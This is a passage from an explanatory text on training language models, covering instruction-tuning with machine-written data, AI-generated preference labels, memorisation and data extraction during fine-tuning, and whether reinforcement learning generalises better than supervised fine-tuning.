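The errors still mattered, since the model did 10% better when the researchers trained it on answers that a stronger OpenAI model had all rewritten. Generating more data helped much less once they had about 16,000 instructions. They also expected the method to help mostly with kinds of task that were already common in GPT-3's original training text, and to leave unusual requests poorly served.

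### Alpaca: borrowing answers from a better model

If better answers help, a developer can use a better model to write them from the start. A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford did this in *Alpaca*, using a simplified version of Self-Instruct. They kept the same 175 starting tasks but used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (the DaVinci003 of the LIMA comparison) to write the data. It produced 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500, or about one cent each. Training LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

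Five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. But the group warned that Alpaca seemed to hallucinate often, even compared with the model it had learned from. In one example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status to Dodoma in 1974.

The one-cent price leaves out what OpenAI spent to make text-davinci-003, including the human labels. Alpaca's developers were copying that model. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, which was one reason Stanford restricted Alpaca to academic research.

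### What models learned from imitating ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023, several groups had reported that small models trained this way nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained base models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, and varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

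They also used two kinds of data. The first was a broad mixture of conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online or researchers had published. The second was a narrow set of about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a standard test of knowledge found in Wikipedia.

Crowd workers were impressed by the models trained on the broad mixture. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Scores on Natural Questions told a different story:

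| Training on ChatGPT's answers | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow set of factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The models that people rated so highly were further from ChatGPT's score on this test than before the training. Their results on tests of general knowledge and programming didn't improve either.

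The difference came from style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained how two reinforcement learning algorithms differ. Each gave an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the imitation model's content was completely wrong, which crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss.

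The fall on Natural Questions may exaggerate how much the models forgot. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply conversationally can lose marks even when it has the fact right. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training data and tests of this kind. Some of the gains from the narrow dataset could likewise come from learning to answer in a few words. Even allowing for both effects, the results do not support the claim that imitation had closed the gap with ChatGPT.

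The models' ratings soon stopped improving with more imitation data but continued to improve with larger base models. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should focus on better base models. They also repeated an earlier prediction that training a model to imitate a more knowledgeable one teaches it to guess. They did not test using ChatGPT to supply comparisons or rewards, which they thought might work better.

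LIMA's main evidence was the preferences of crowd workers, along with matching verdicts from GPT-4. Gudibande and colleagues found that style swayed both kinds of judge, so those ratings can't establish whether LIMA's answers were accurate.

### Comparisons made by a model

A language model can also replace the people who compare answers. Developers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The rest of the process can stay the same as in RLHF.

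Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback at Google. They gave a large model, PaLM 2, a prompt with two numbered answers, asked it to explain which was better, and then measured the probability it assigned to "1" and to "2". Models tend to favour an answer for its position, so the researchers repeated each question with the order reversed and averaged the results. If an answer gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its final label is 0.6.

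They then trained a much smaller model on either human or AI comparisons, and asked people to judge its output:

| Result, as judged by people | AI comparisons | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the instruction-tuned model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the instruction-tuned model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

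On harmless dialogue, the instruction-tuned model scored 64%. When people compared summaries from the model trained on AI comparisons with those from the model trained on human comparisons, they chose each model half the time. Both models' advantage over the instruction-tuned model came partly from writing longer answers. After a correction for length, their summary scores against it dropped to 59% and 61%, but AI and human comparisons still produced about equally good models.

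Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI comparison costs 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. They based the AI figure on the price of GPT-4, which they didn't use in their experiments, and neither figure includes set-up or annotator training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, puts 2026 prices at less than one cent for an AI preference and $1 or more for a human one.

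The AI's verdicts on summaries matched people's 78% of the time. The researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeller felt sure of the choice, which are presumably easier, so this figure may overstate how well the AI compares with human labellers, who agreed with one another 73 to 77% of the time on the same dataset. For helpful dialogue, the AI agreed with people 69% of the time. Agreement also depended heavily on model size. The smallest version of PaLM 2 matched people's choices on just 63% of summaries, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position even after the two answers were swapped.

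The book describes AI preferences as low in noise and high in bias. Human labellers make many scattered mistakes, which partly cancel out when their answers are combined. If three people each choose correctly 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A model that wrongly favours long answers will do so repeatedly, so asking it more often doesn't help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares the book's title, warns that such bias can distort what the trained model learns to aim for.

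The judge may also be weak at the task the developer wants to improve. *HRLAIF* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to rank nine answers to each prompt, at a cost of ¥0.32 per prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so each pair cost less than ¥0.01, compared with ¥6.3 for a pair judged by three people. But GPT-3.5 was significantly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A modified method for some kinds of task raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and cost ¥0.03 more per prompt.

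### Sending only some comparisons to people

AI labels are cheap and often right, so a developer might pay people to correct only the doubtful ones. But when Lee and colleagues simply added AI comparisons to a full set of human ones, the resulting model did no better than one trained on the human comparisons alone.

*RLTHF* (2025) uses human labels more selectively. GPT-4o labels the comparisons, and the method then selects some for people to label over several rounds. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, this raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels for only 6% of the data. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%.

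The percentages make the method look slightly better than it is. They refer to the full dataset, but the method worked best on a quarter of it, so people labelled about a quarter of the comparisons it used. The saving is still large. At $1 for a human label and one cent for an AI label, 10,000 human comparisons cost $10,000. Having the AI label all 10,000 and people then label 600 costs $700.

### Where human answers still matter

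Developers of open models still use instruction-tuning, but they no longer need people to write most of their data. Language models can write demonstrations, and in *Tulu 3* they wrote the answers in the preference data.

When a program can check the answers, the demonstrations may not need to teach much. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. A minimal amount of instruction-tuning, enough to teach the structure of an answer, prepared the model for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning. The authors expect larger models to need even less, but they haven't tested this. The result is also of little help to a developer whose task has no automatic check.

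People are harder to replace where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Lee and colleagues, whose results favour AI comparisons, still recommend carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. The book on RLHF recommends that beginners try AI feedback first, with larger projects likely to add human feedback later. Neither recommendation is based on a direct comparison of expert demonstrations with machine-written ones. But both are consistent with the high rates that laboratories pay doctors and lawyers, whose answers are valuable mainly where the best available model can't yet be trusted to write or judge them.

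## How imitation training leads to memorisation

Whether a doctor or a language model wrote the demonstration, the instruction-tuning loss reaches zero only when the model gives that exact text a probability of 1, and so would reproduce it word for word every time. Learning the task well isn't enough to reach zero loss, because most instructions have several good answers and the instruction doesn't indicate which one the writer chose. To lower the loss beyond what learning the task achieves, the model has to memorise the writer's choice.

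### One demonstration and two good answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, each treated as a single outcome instead of a string of tokens. The model gives a probability of 0.60 to A, which is a good answer, 0.38 to B, which is equally good, and 0.02 to C, which is wrong. The demonstration happens to be B.

The model computes these probabilities from a score s for each answer:

p(A) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C))]

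and likewise for B and C. The loss is −log p(B). Its gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each score rises, and for this formula it is simply the answer's probability, minus 1 if that answer is the demonstration:

- A: 0.60
- B: 0.38 − 1 = −0.62
- C: 0.02

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. This raises B's score and lowers the other two, but it pushes A's down thirty times as hard as C's. Nothing in the loss reflects that A is a good answer. A gets the larger push only because the model gave it a higher probability than C.

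With a step size of 1, a single update changes the probabilities to about 0.31 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.019 for C. This roughly halves the probability of A but barely changes that of C, the wrong answer.

More demonstrations for the same prompt would solve this. If 60 of 100 writers gave answer A and 40 gave B, the average gradient would be zero for A, −0.02 for B and 0.02 for C, so training would leave A's score unchanged and move a little probability from C to B. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as people do. But an instruction dataset normally has only one answer per instruction, so if that answer is B, the loss is lowest when the model gives B every time.

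Suppose a labeller compares A with C and prefers A. The DPO loss depends on the difference between log p(A) and log p(C), which equals s(A) − s(C) because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. B's score doesn't appear in the loss. At the start of training, with β = 0.1, the gradient is −0.05 for A and 0.05 for C, so training pushes the good answer's score up and the wrong answer's score down by equal amounts. If labellers compare A with B instead, they have no reason to favour either, and if their votes split evenly, the two pushes cancel.

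Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for A or B and 0 for C has a similar effect. Ignoring any KL penalty, the average change in an answer's score is its probability multiplied by (its reward minus the average reward). The average reward here is 0.98, so the scores of A and B rise and only C's falls.

| Training signal | Push on A (good) | Push on B (good) | Push on C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
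| One demonstration of B | −0.60 | +0.62 | −0.02 |
| A preferred to C (DPO, β = 0.1) | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Reward of 1 for A or B, 0 for C | +0.012 | +0.008 | −0.020 |

(The sizes are comparable within a row but not between rows.)

The comparison can still lower B's probability, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If A's score rises by 0.5 and C's falls by 0.5, B's probability drops from 0.38 to about 0.28, even though its score hasn't changed.

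Real models choose one token at a time, and the same gradient rule applies to each token. Two good answers usually share many tokens, which reduces the conflict between them. All prompts also share the same parameters, so raising the probability of B for one prompt changes the answers to similar prompts. Instruction-tuning depends on this sharing to generalise, but the sharing can also spread one writer's accidental phrasing to other answers.

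### Goldberg's case against demonstrations

The example quantifies the objection that people can phrase an answer in many valid ways, which Goldberg calls the "diversity argument". Instruction-tuning may even train a model to use a phrasing that is hard to learn when the model can already produce an equally good one.

The example also suggests why he could find this argument intuitive but unconvincing. The update made A less likely even though it was a good answer, but a user would hardly notice, since the model still gave a good answer 98% of the time. Losing a good answer matters more if it was the only one the model could produce reliably, or if its replacement is a memorised phrase that doesn't suit other prompts.

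His argument about negative feedback comes from learning theory, where a learner tries to work out a rule from a teacher. If the teacher only gives examples, a careless or hostile teacher can mislead the learner by leaving out the important cases. If the learner can propose answers and hear whether they are right, the teacher can't hide the learner's mistakes without lying.

Suppose a dataset contains questions about the capitals of France, Japan and Egypt. The answers, Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, are also the largest cities in those countries, so the demonstrations fit the rules "name the capital" and "name the largest city" equally well. A model that has learned the wrong rule will answer "Sydney" for Australia, and a scorer who marks this wrong exposes the mistake. A demonstration with the answer "Canberra" would also expose it, but the dataset's author would have to think of including one.

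The loss lowers the probability of every answer other than the demonstration, which is a form of negative feedback. But it penalises A and C according to how likely the model is to produce them, regardless of whether they are right. Useful negative feedback does not require reinforcement learning. A reader of Goldberg's post asked whether a supervised loss on preferences could provide it, and DPO is such a loss.

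Goldberg accepted that both arguments rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice. He put more weight on another argument, that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to make things up.

### Repeated epochs

Developers often train a model on the same dataset for several epochs, and each epoch pushes it towards the same answers. To check for overfitting, they set aside some demonstrations and measure the loss on those. If this validation loss starts to rise while the training loss is still falling, the model is fitting details of the training answers that don't carry over to new ones, and the usual advice is to stop training.

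Ouyang and colleagues ignored that advice for InstructGPT and trained for 16 epochs. The validation loss of their instruction-tuned models began to rise after one epoch, but further training kept improving both human ratings and the reward model's scores.

This is probably because validation loss measures whether the model predicts one particular answer, while people judge the answer it gives. Suppose the update in the example above also shifted the probabilities for a similar held-out prompt, where the reference answer is A. The loss on that prompt would more than double, from 0.51 to 1.17, although the model would be slightly less likely to give a wrong answer. A rising validation loss can therefore mean that the model has settled on one good way of answering, but it can also mean that the model has started to copy training examples. Labellers who rate one answer at a time cannot detect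 this copying.

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) measured copying directly. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. After each epoch, they gave the model 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether it reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly.

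Copying rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the model reached its best task score or its best validation perplexity (a measure that rises and falls with the loss). A developer who stops training at the usual point may therefore already have a model that reproduces some of its training data. Larger models in the Pythia family, which all share the same original training data, also showed more partial copying of the examples they later memorised.

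Exact copying is the easiest kind of memorisation to count. A model can also learn surface patterns, such as the form an answer should take, without reproducing any single example.

### Learning the format of an answer

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested for surface patterns by removing most of the content from the instructions. They used Super-NaturalInstructions, where each task has a written definition and worked examples. They cut the definition down to a list of the permitted labels for classification tasks, and removed it for tasks that required writing text. In a separate experiment, they replaced the worked example with one whose answer had the right format but was wrong.

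They trained a 770-million-parameter model on each version and tested it on unfamiliar tasks. The model trained and tested with stripped definitions did almost as well as the one given the originals, whether it had 10 or 800 training examples per task. Wrong worked examples also made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, although at 200 the model given correct worked examples did slightly better.

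Training on one example per task raised the share of exactly correct answers on classification tasks from about 13% to 43%. It also raised the share of answers that were one of the permitted labels from 27% to 97%. Kung and Peng calculated that choosing a permitted label at random would score 42.6%, so almost all of the improvement could have come from learning which labels are permitted and then guessing.

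With more data, the model did better than guessing, scoring 52% with 200 examples per task. Poor formatting can also hide what a model can do. T0, an older instruction-tuned model, scored 34% on the same tests, worse than guessing, because only about 65% of its answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted labels, it scored 51%, higher than their own model under the same restriction.

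These results come from an early period of instruction-tuning, when researchers mostly trained on repurposed datasets of short, labelled tasks. But when Kung and Peng repeated the main experiment with LLaMA 7B, stripping the definitions lowered its classification score only from 59% to 57%. They also tested Alpaca without training it on these tasks. Stripping the definitions lowered its score by about 3 points on classification, but by nearly 10 points, from 44.4 to 34.8, on tasks that required writing text. Alpaca had learned from a wide range of open-ended instructions, and the wording of the definition clearly affected its answers on the text-writing tasks.

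The study included no model trained with RLHF and none above 7 billion parameters. Kung and Peng also acknowledge that a base model may already understand instructions to some degree. The results suggest that a high score on unfamiliar tasks of the same kind doesn't prove that a model has learned to use instructions. Later researchers have used harder tests, in which the rules of a task change after training.

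### Phrases borrowed from training answers

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, searched models' mistakes for traces of the training data. They compared two methods of instruction-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in the model, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones.

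For example, a single layer might contain a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or nearly 17 million. LoRA could instead learn two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. This trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The loss function is the same, but the model has much less room to store details.

Ghosh and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by having each fine-tuned model write an answer and checking, at every position, which token the base model would have chosen after the same text. With LoRA, the base model would mostly have chosen the same tokens. The differences came mainly at the start of sentences and in stylistic words such as "However" and "typically". Full fine-tuning changed many more tokens, of every kind, throughout the answer.

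Four experts then marked phrases in the answers that were false or useless to the person asking, which is a broader definition of hallucination than usual. They searched the training data for the source of these phrases, looking for an example about a related idea. They traced 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen phrases to such an example for fully fine-tuned models, and 13.9% of 500 for LoRA models.

One model, asked to name the longest and shortest words in English, took part of its answer from a training example about the longest basketball tournament and part from another about the smallest atom. A second model, asked what causes the northern lights, instead described places to see them, as an answer in its training data did.

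The 87% figure is a share of the bad phrases, so it shows where the mistakes came from but not how common they were. It also depends on the experts' judgement. Ghosh and colleagues call the links causal, but automatic checks gave weaker support. The answers' average similarity to their supposed sources was a modest 0.418, and keywords led back to the source 61.6% of the time. Removing the suspect examples and retraining the model would establish the cause more directly.

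The difference between the two methods is still large, and it is consistent with GPT-4's ratings of the answers. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples scored higher for factual accuracy and usefulness than a fully fine-tuned one trained on 326,000. On medical questions, a LoRA model with general training did better than a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples. But more data hardly improved the LoRA models, as one would expect if they were learning only how to begin and phrase an answer.

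These experiments, on Llama 2 and other models of its time, show that instruction-tuning leads to more copying when it can change the whole model. They did not include DPO or RLHF, so they can't show whether training on comparisons would have led to less copying.

### How much code models recited

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compared these kinds of training. Its models filled gaps in Python programs, and the test data were 6,554 short programs that Google's Gemini Ultra wrote for the purpose.

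Programmers write many lines in the same way, so a correct completion doesn't prove that a model has seen the program before. Pappu and colleagues therefore counted a program as memorised only if the model's completion differed from the original by at most about 10% of its characters and a control model that had never trained on the test programs did not come as close. They also removed very short answers and answers the model could have copied from the prompt.

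The researchers planted 100 invented file paths containing people's names in some of the programs, to stand in for personal data. Each path appeared in about 15 programs.

| How the model trained on the test programs | Model | Lines of code memorised | Planted file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| RLHF, with the programs in the reward model's data | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
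| Direct preference training (IPO) | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference training (IPO) | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning here uses the same next-token loss as instruction-tuning. Identity preference optimization (IPO) is related to DPO but is based on slightly different assumptions about preferences.

RLHF's low figures are consistent with its training method. The preferred code is used to train the reward model, but the language model receives only a numerical score and is never trained to reproduce that code. IPO, like instruction-tuning, trains the language model directly on the preferred text, in this case by making it more likely than the rejected text. It led to about as much copying of whole lines as instruction-tuning did. The two methods were tested on different base models, though, so the gap between 17.6% and 18.2% doesn't show which causes more copying.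 The IPO-trained model also reproduced almost none of the file paths, so IPO's high rate may not apply to every kind of data.

RLHF normally follows instruction-tuning, so what matters in practice is whether it removes memories that are already there. Pappu and colleagues took 319 programs that a model had memorised during fine-tuning and then applied reinforcement learning using other data. Between 43% and 47% of the programs stayed memorised. (The paper's abstract calls this a majority.)

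The fine-tuned model reproduced the planted file paths in 54.8% of completions. This figure didn't change with the strongest KL penalty, but it fell to 46.8% with a medium penalty and 12.6% with the weakest. The strongest penalty best preserves what a model learned from demonstrations, including what it memorised.

The model could also memorise prompts used during reinforcement learning, but after 70 epochs it could continue fewer than 0.5% of them. The rate stayed below 1% with the larger Gemini Pro, and with text from LIMA as well as code.

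### How much training data came back from open models

More recent work suggests that counting near-exact copies misses a good deal of memorisation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared text generated by OLMo 2 13B with the closest match among the model's 939,000 published instruction-tuning examples. Almost none of the text counted as a near-copy by a common standard, a character-level similarity of at least 0.9.

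Barbero and colleagues then compared texts by meaning. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a similarity score above 0.95 as a match. This found at least ten times as much memorised material by their estimate, which they call conservative.

In one case, OLMo wrote a multiple-choice question that asked for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. A training example had the same question, the same correct option and the same oddly typed working. Some of the wrong options had different numbers, which reduced the character similarity to 0.70, but the embedding score was 0.99. Most people would say the model had memorised this question.

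Other matches are harder to judge, because a model that has learned to write typical school maths questions will sometimes write one very like a question in its training data. Pappu and colleagues used a control model to rule out such coincidences, while Barbero and colleagues used a high threshold that they chose by reading examples. They also found that OLMo was more likely to reproduce examples when similar ones had appeared earlier in its training, so instruction-tuning may not be the only cause. A tenfold increase on a tiny number is also weak evidence of what share of the whole dataset a model can recite.

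Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the recovered text was useful. They trained a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, on about 930,000 generated examples and compared it with one trained on the original data:

| Benchmark | Original data | Recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following precise instructions | 66.2% | 50.3% |

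The recovered data worked nearly as well as the original on most of the eight benchmarks, with a large gap only in following precise instructions. If a developer has paid for expert demonstrations, anyone with a copy of the finished model may be able to get much of the value of those demonstrations for free. The result is weaker evidence of recitation, because Gemini 2.5 filtered and processed the examples first, and Self-Instruct had already shown that a model can learn a lot from new examples that another run of the same model invents.

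Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers, reproduced some of its training questions word for word, even though this kind of training scores the model's answers and never trains it to predict the question. Many of the questions were more likely under the trained model than under the base model, and the probability of some rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation that applies to instruction-tuning too, where the loss usually leaves out the question. Let g(answer) be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the answer more likely most quickly, and g(question) the same for the question. After a small training step of size η towards the answer, the change in the question's log-probability is approximately

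η × g(answer) · g(question)

where the dot multiplies the two directions together, number by number, and adds up the results. If the directions mostly agree, learning the answer makes the question more likely as a side effect. This seems plausible for a question and answer with much of their wording in common, but the researchers present it as speculation.

Their findings don't contradict the low rates for reinforcement learning in Pappu and colleagues' study. Pappu and colleagues measured the share of prompts that a model could complete almost exactly, while the other team looked for any questions that the model reproduced and for changes in the questions' probability. The rewards also differed, since Open-Reasoner-Zero learned from correct answers and not from people's preferences. But we can no longer safely assume that a model can't memorise text just because the loss excludes it.

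### Ways to reduce memorisation

Several remedies keep instruction-tuning but change the data or the loss. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers, suspecting that long demonstrations push a model to keep writing beyond its knowledge. In a human evaluation, the model fully fine-tuned on the shorter answers hallucinated less and scored higher for factual accuracy and helpfulness, but its answers had less depth. They also tried filtering the training data, making the instructions more complex, and adding random noise to the model's input during training. All three improved on plain full fine-tuning with Alpaca's data, but none did as well as LoRA.

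Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, had the model learn to predict the instruction as well as the answer. If the instruction has m tokens and the answer has n, the loss becomes

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to m + n

where x is the instruction followed by the answer. (The sum skips fixed markers, such as the ones that show whose turn it is.) A short answer gives the model only a few tokens to learn from, and it can soon fit them too closely. Adding a long instruction gives it more varied text to predict, so the answer no longer dominates the training.

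The results fit that explanation. With LIMA's data, the new method gave a higher loss than ordinary instruction-tuning on the training answers (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on answers from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). Its answers to training instructions also overlapped less with the demonstrations on all seven datasets, though the reductions were modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest was from 61.0 to 53.9, and for LIMA the overlap fell from 18.2 to 17.3.

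Its effect on quality varied more. On one set of 13,533 examples with long instructions and short answers, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to text-davinci-003's rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. With LIMA, that share didn't improve. The method worked best when instructions were much longer than answers or when there were few examples, and Shi and colleagues don't suggest it as a general replacement.

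The new loss may also have an unmeasured drawback. It trains the model to reproduce instructions as well as answers, but only the answers were checked for copying. If the instructions came from customers, learning to predict them could make the model more likely to recite something private.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes weighting the instruction and the answer separately, so that a developer can count the instruction in part. Ordinary instruction-tuning, which ignores the instruction, and Shi and colleagues' method, which counts it in full, are then two settings of the same formula. The researchers trained 525 models with different weights, across several model families, sizes and datasets.

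Shi and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty, like the one in RLHF, when instruction-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 9,000 examples. Without the penalty, training lowered the model's average score on 18 standard tests from 49.3 to 45.5. With it, the average stayed at 49.3, but the model barely learned to follow instructions. Its win rate against GPT-4 in open-ended writing was 0.04%, compared with 2.28% without the penalty and 0.01% for the base model. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, which does much less harm in RLHF because the starting model already follows instructions.

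Slack and Al Moubayed watch for signs of copying and stop training before it sets in. They measured how many runs of four, five or six tokens a model's output shared with the original text, in any order. Examples that the model went on to memorise usually scored well above the rest one epoch earlier. Stopping training once the average score on the training data passed 20 out of 100 reduced exact copying while reducing performance only slightly. They also added a term to the loss to discourage these shared runs. This cut copying by up to 40% and harmed performance less than an existing method did. They chose the threshold of 20 by trial on sets of no more than 5,000 examples, so a developer with a much larger dataset would need to check it again.

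## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better

Changing the rules of a task after training can reveal fixed routines that a search for copied text would miss. A model should adapt to the new rules if it uses the ones in its prompt, but will carry on as before if it has learned a fixed routine. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, and its title has become a common summary of the difference.

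The paper used an automatic check of each answer as the reward, with no reward model or comparisons between pairs of answers, so it doesn't test preference-based training.

### New rules for a card game and a navigation task

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four cards and has to combine their values to make 24, using each card once. In the training prompts, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test prompts, they count as 11, 12 and 13. With an ace, a three, a six and a king, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24 is correct under the training rule. Under the test rule the king counts as 13, so one correct answer is (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24.

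In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real city streets to a destination, choosing each move. In training it turns by compass direction, such as north or southwest, but at test time it must use commands such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks have a version in text and a version with images.

A program scored every attempt. In the card game, a correct equation earned 5 points, a valid equation with the wrong total lost 1, and most illegal equations lost 3. After a failure, the model received an error message and could try again, with a limit of five attempts.

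Chu and colleagues first instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on each task. From that shared starting point, they gave one copy more instruction-tuning and another copy reinforcement learning with PPO, using equal amounts of compute. These are the scores under the changed rules:

| Task | Starting model | After more instruction-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
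| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved within the allowed attempts, and the navigation scores are the share of individual moves that were correct. Reinforcement learning improved every score, but only by 3 to 11 points. Most of the gap between the methods comes from how far scores fell with instruction-tuning. The navigation scores also make the results look better than they were, because one wrong move spoils a route. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the new commands.

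Chu and colleagues also kept the rules the same and changed what the model saw. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 23.6% to 41.2%, while instruction-tuning lowered it to 13.7%. They also trained the model on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in cities around the world. The starting model completed 3 of these routes (16.7%), compared with 14 (77.8%) after reinforcement learning and 2 (11.1%) after instruction-tuning. The gain from reinforcement learning is large, but the loss from instruction-tuning is only one route.

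Reinforcement learning also generalised better with more attempts per hand. In the text card game, Chu and colleagues found that it improved the score under the new rule by 0.48 points with one attempt and by 5.99 points with ten.

Instruction-tuning was still necessary. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program couldn't extract an equation to score. They note that other base models can manage without this stage. Too much instruction-tuning was also a problem. Reinforcement learning couldn't restore the performance of a heavily overfitted navigation model that got fewer than 1% of moves right under the new commands.

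Chu and colleagues concluded that the memorisation came from instruction-tuning itself and not from the data. They had also tried demonstrations that included mistakes and error messages, and the model still got worse under the new card rule. But those demonstrations all used the same rule for face cards, so the model never needed to read it.

One of the changed-rule prompts printed in their appendix also contradicts itself. The task description counts face cards as 11, 12 and 13, but the answer template counts them as 10. This may be a misprint. If the real test prompts had the same fault, it would have affected both methods but misled a model trained on the old rule the most.

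### Whether the model had lost the skill or ignored the prompt

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When they changed the commands to 1, 2, 3 and 4, Qwen's success rate fell from 98% to zero.

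They then showed the model prompts with the numbered commands but scored its moves by the old ones, and it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied in training. The same happened to Llama in the card game. It scored 71% under the training rule, zero when face cards counted as 5, and 68% when the prompt gave a new rule but the program scored its answers by the old one.

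This follows from the instruction-tuning loss. If the commands never change, using them doesn't improve next-token prediction. The demonstrations fit two rules equally well, as with the capitals that are also the largest cities, and the model learned the rule that didn't depend on the commands.

Lin and colleagues therefore varied the prompts. For each Sokoban example, they replaced the four commands with random words and gave their meanings in the prompt. For the card game, they trained with several values for the face cards. They also tried demonstrations with the full reasoning instead of only the answer. Qwen's success rates were:

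| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, numbered commands | Cards, face cards worth 10 | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 61% | 6% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 78% | 7% |
| With reasoning | 100% | 80% | 95% | 86% |
| With reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 93% | 80% |

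Varied prompts almost solved the problem in Sokoban but made hardly any difference on the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. When face cards were worth 5 or 7 instead, varied prompts raised success from about 24% to about 70%. The higher values also require arithmetic with numbers the model hadn't practised, and demonstrations of the reasoning helped most there.

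The comparison with reinforcement learning has some weaknesses. Lin and colleagues didn't report a reinforcement learning run with varied prompts, and their run with Llama was a weak baseline, reaching only 43% on Sokoban with the original commands. They chose the best version of each model by its average score on the tests themselves, which slightly inflates all the results. The demonstrations with reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so instruction-tuning did well partly by copying a model that reinforcement learning had trained.

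### Staying close to the starting model

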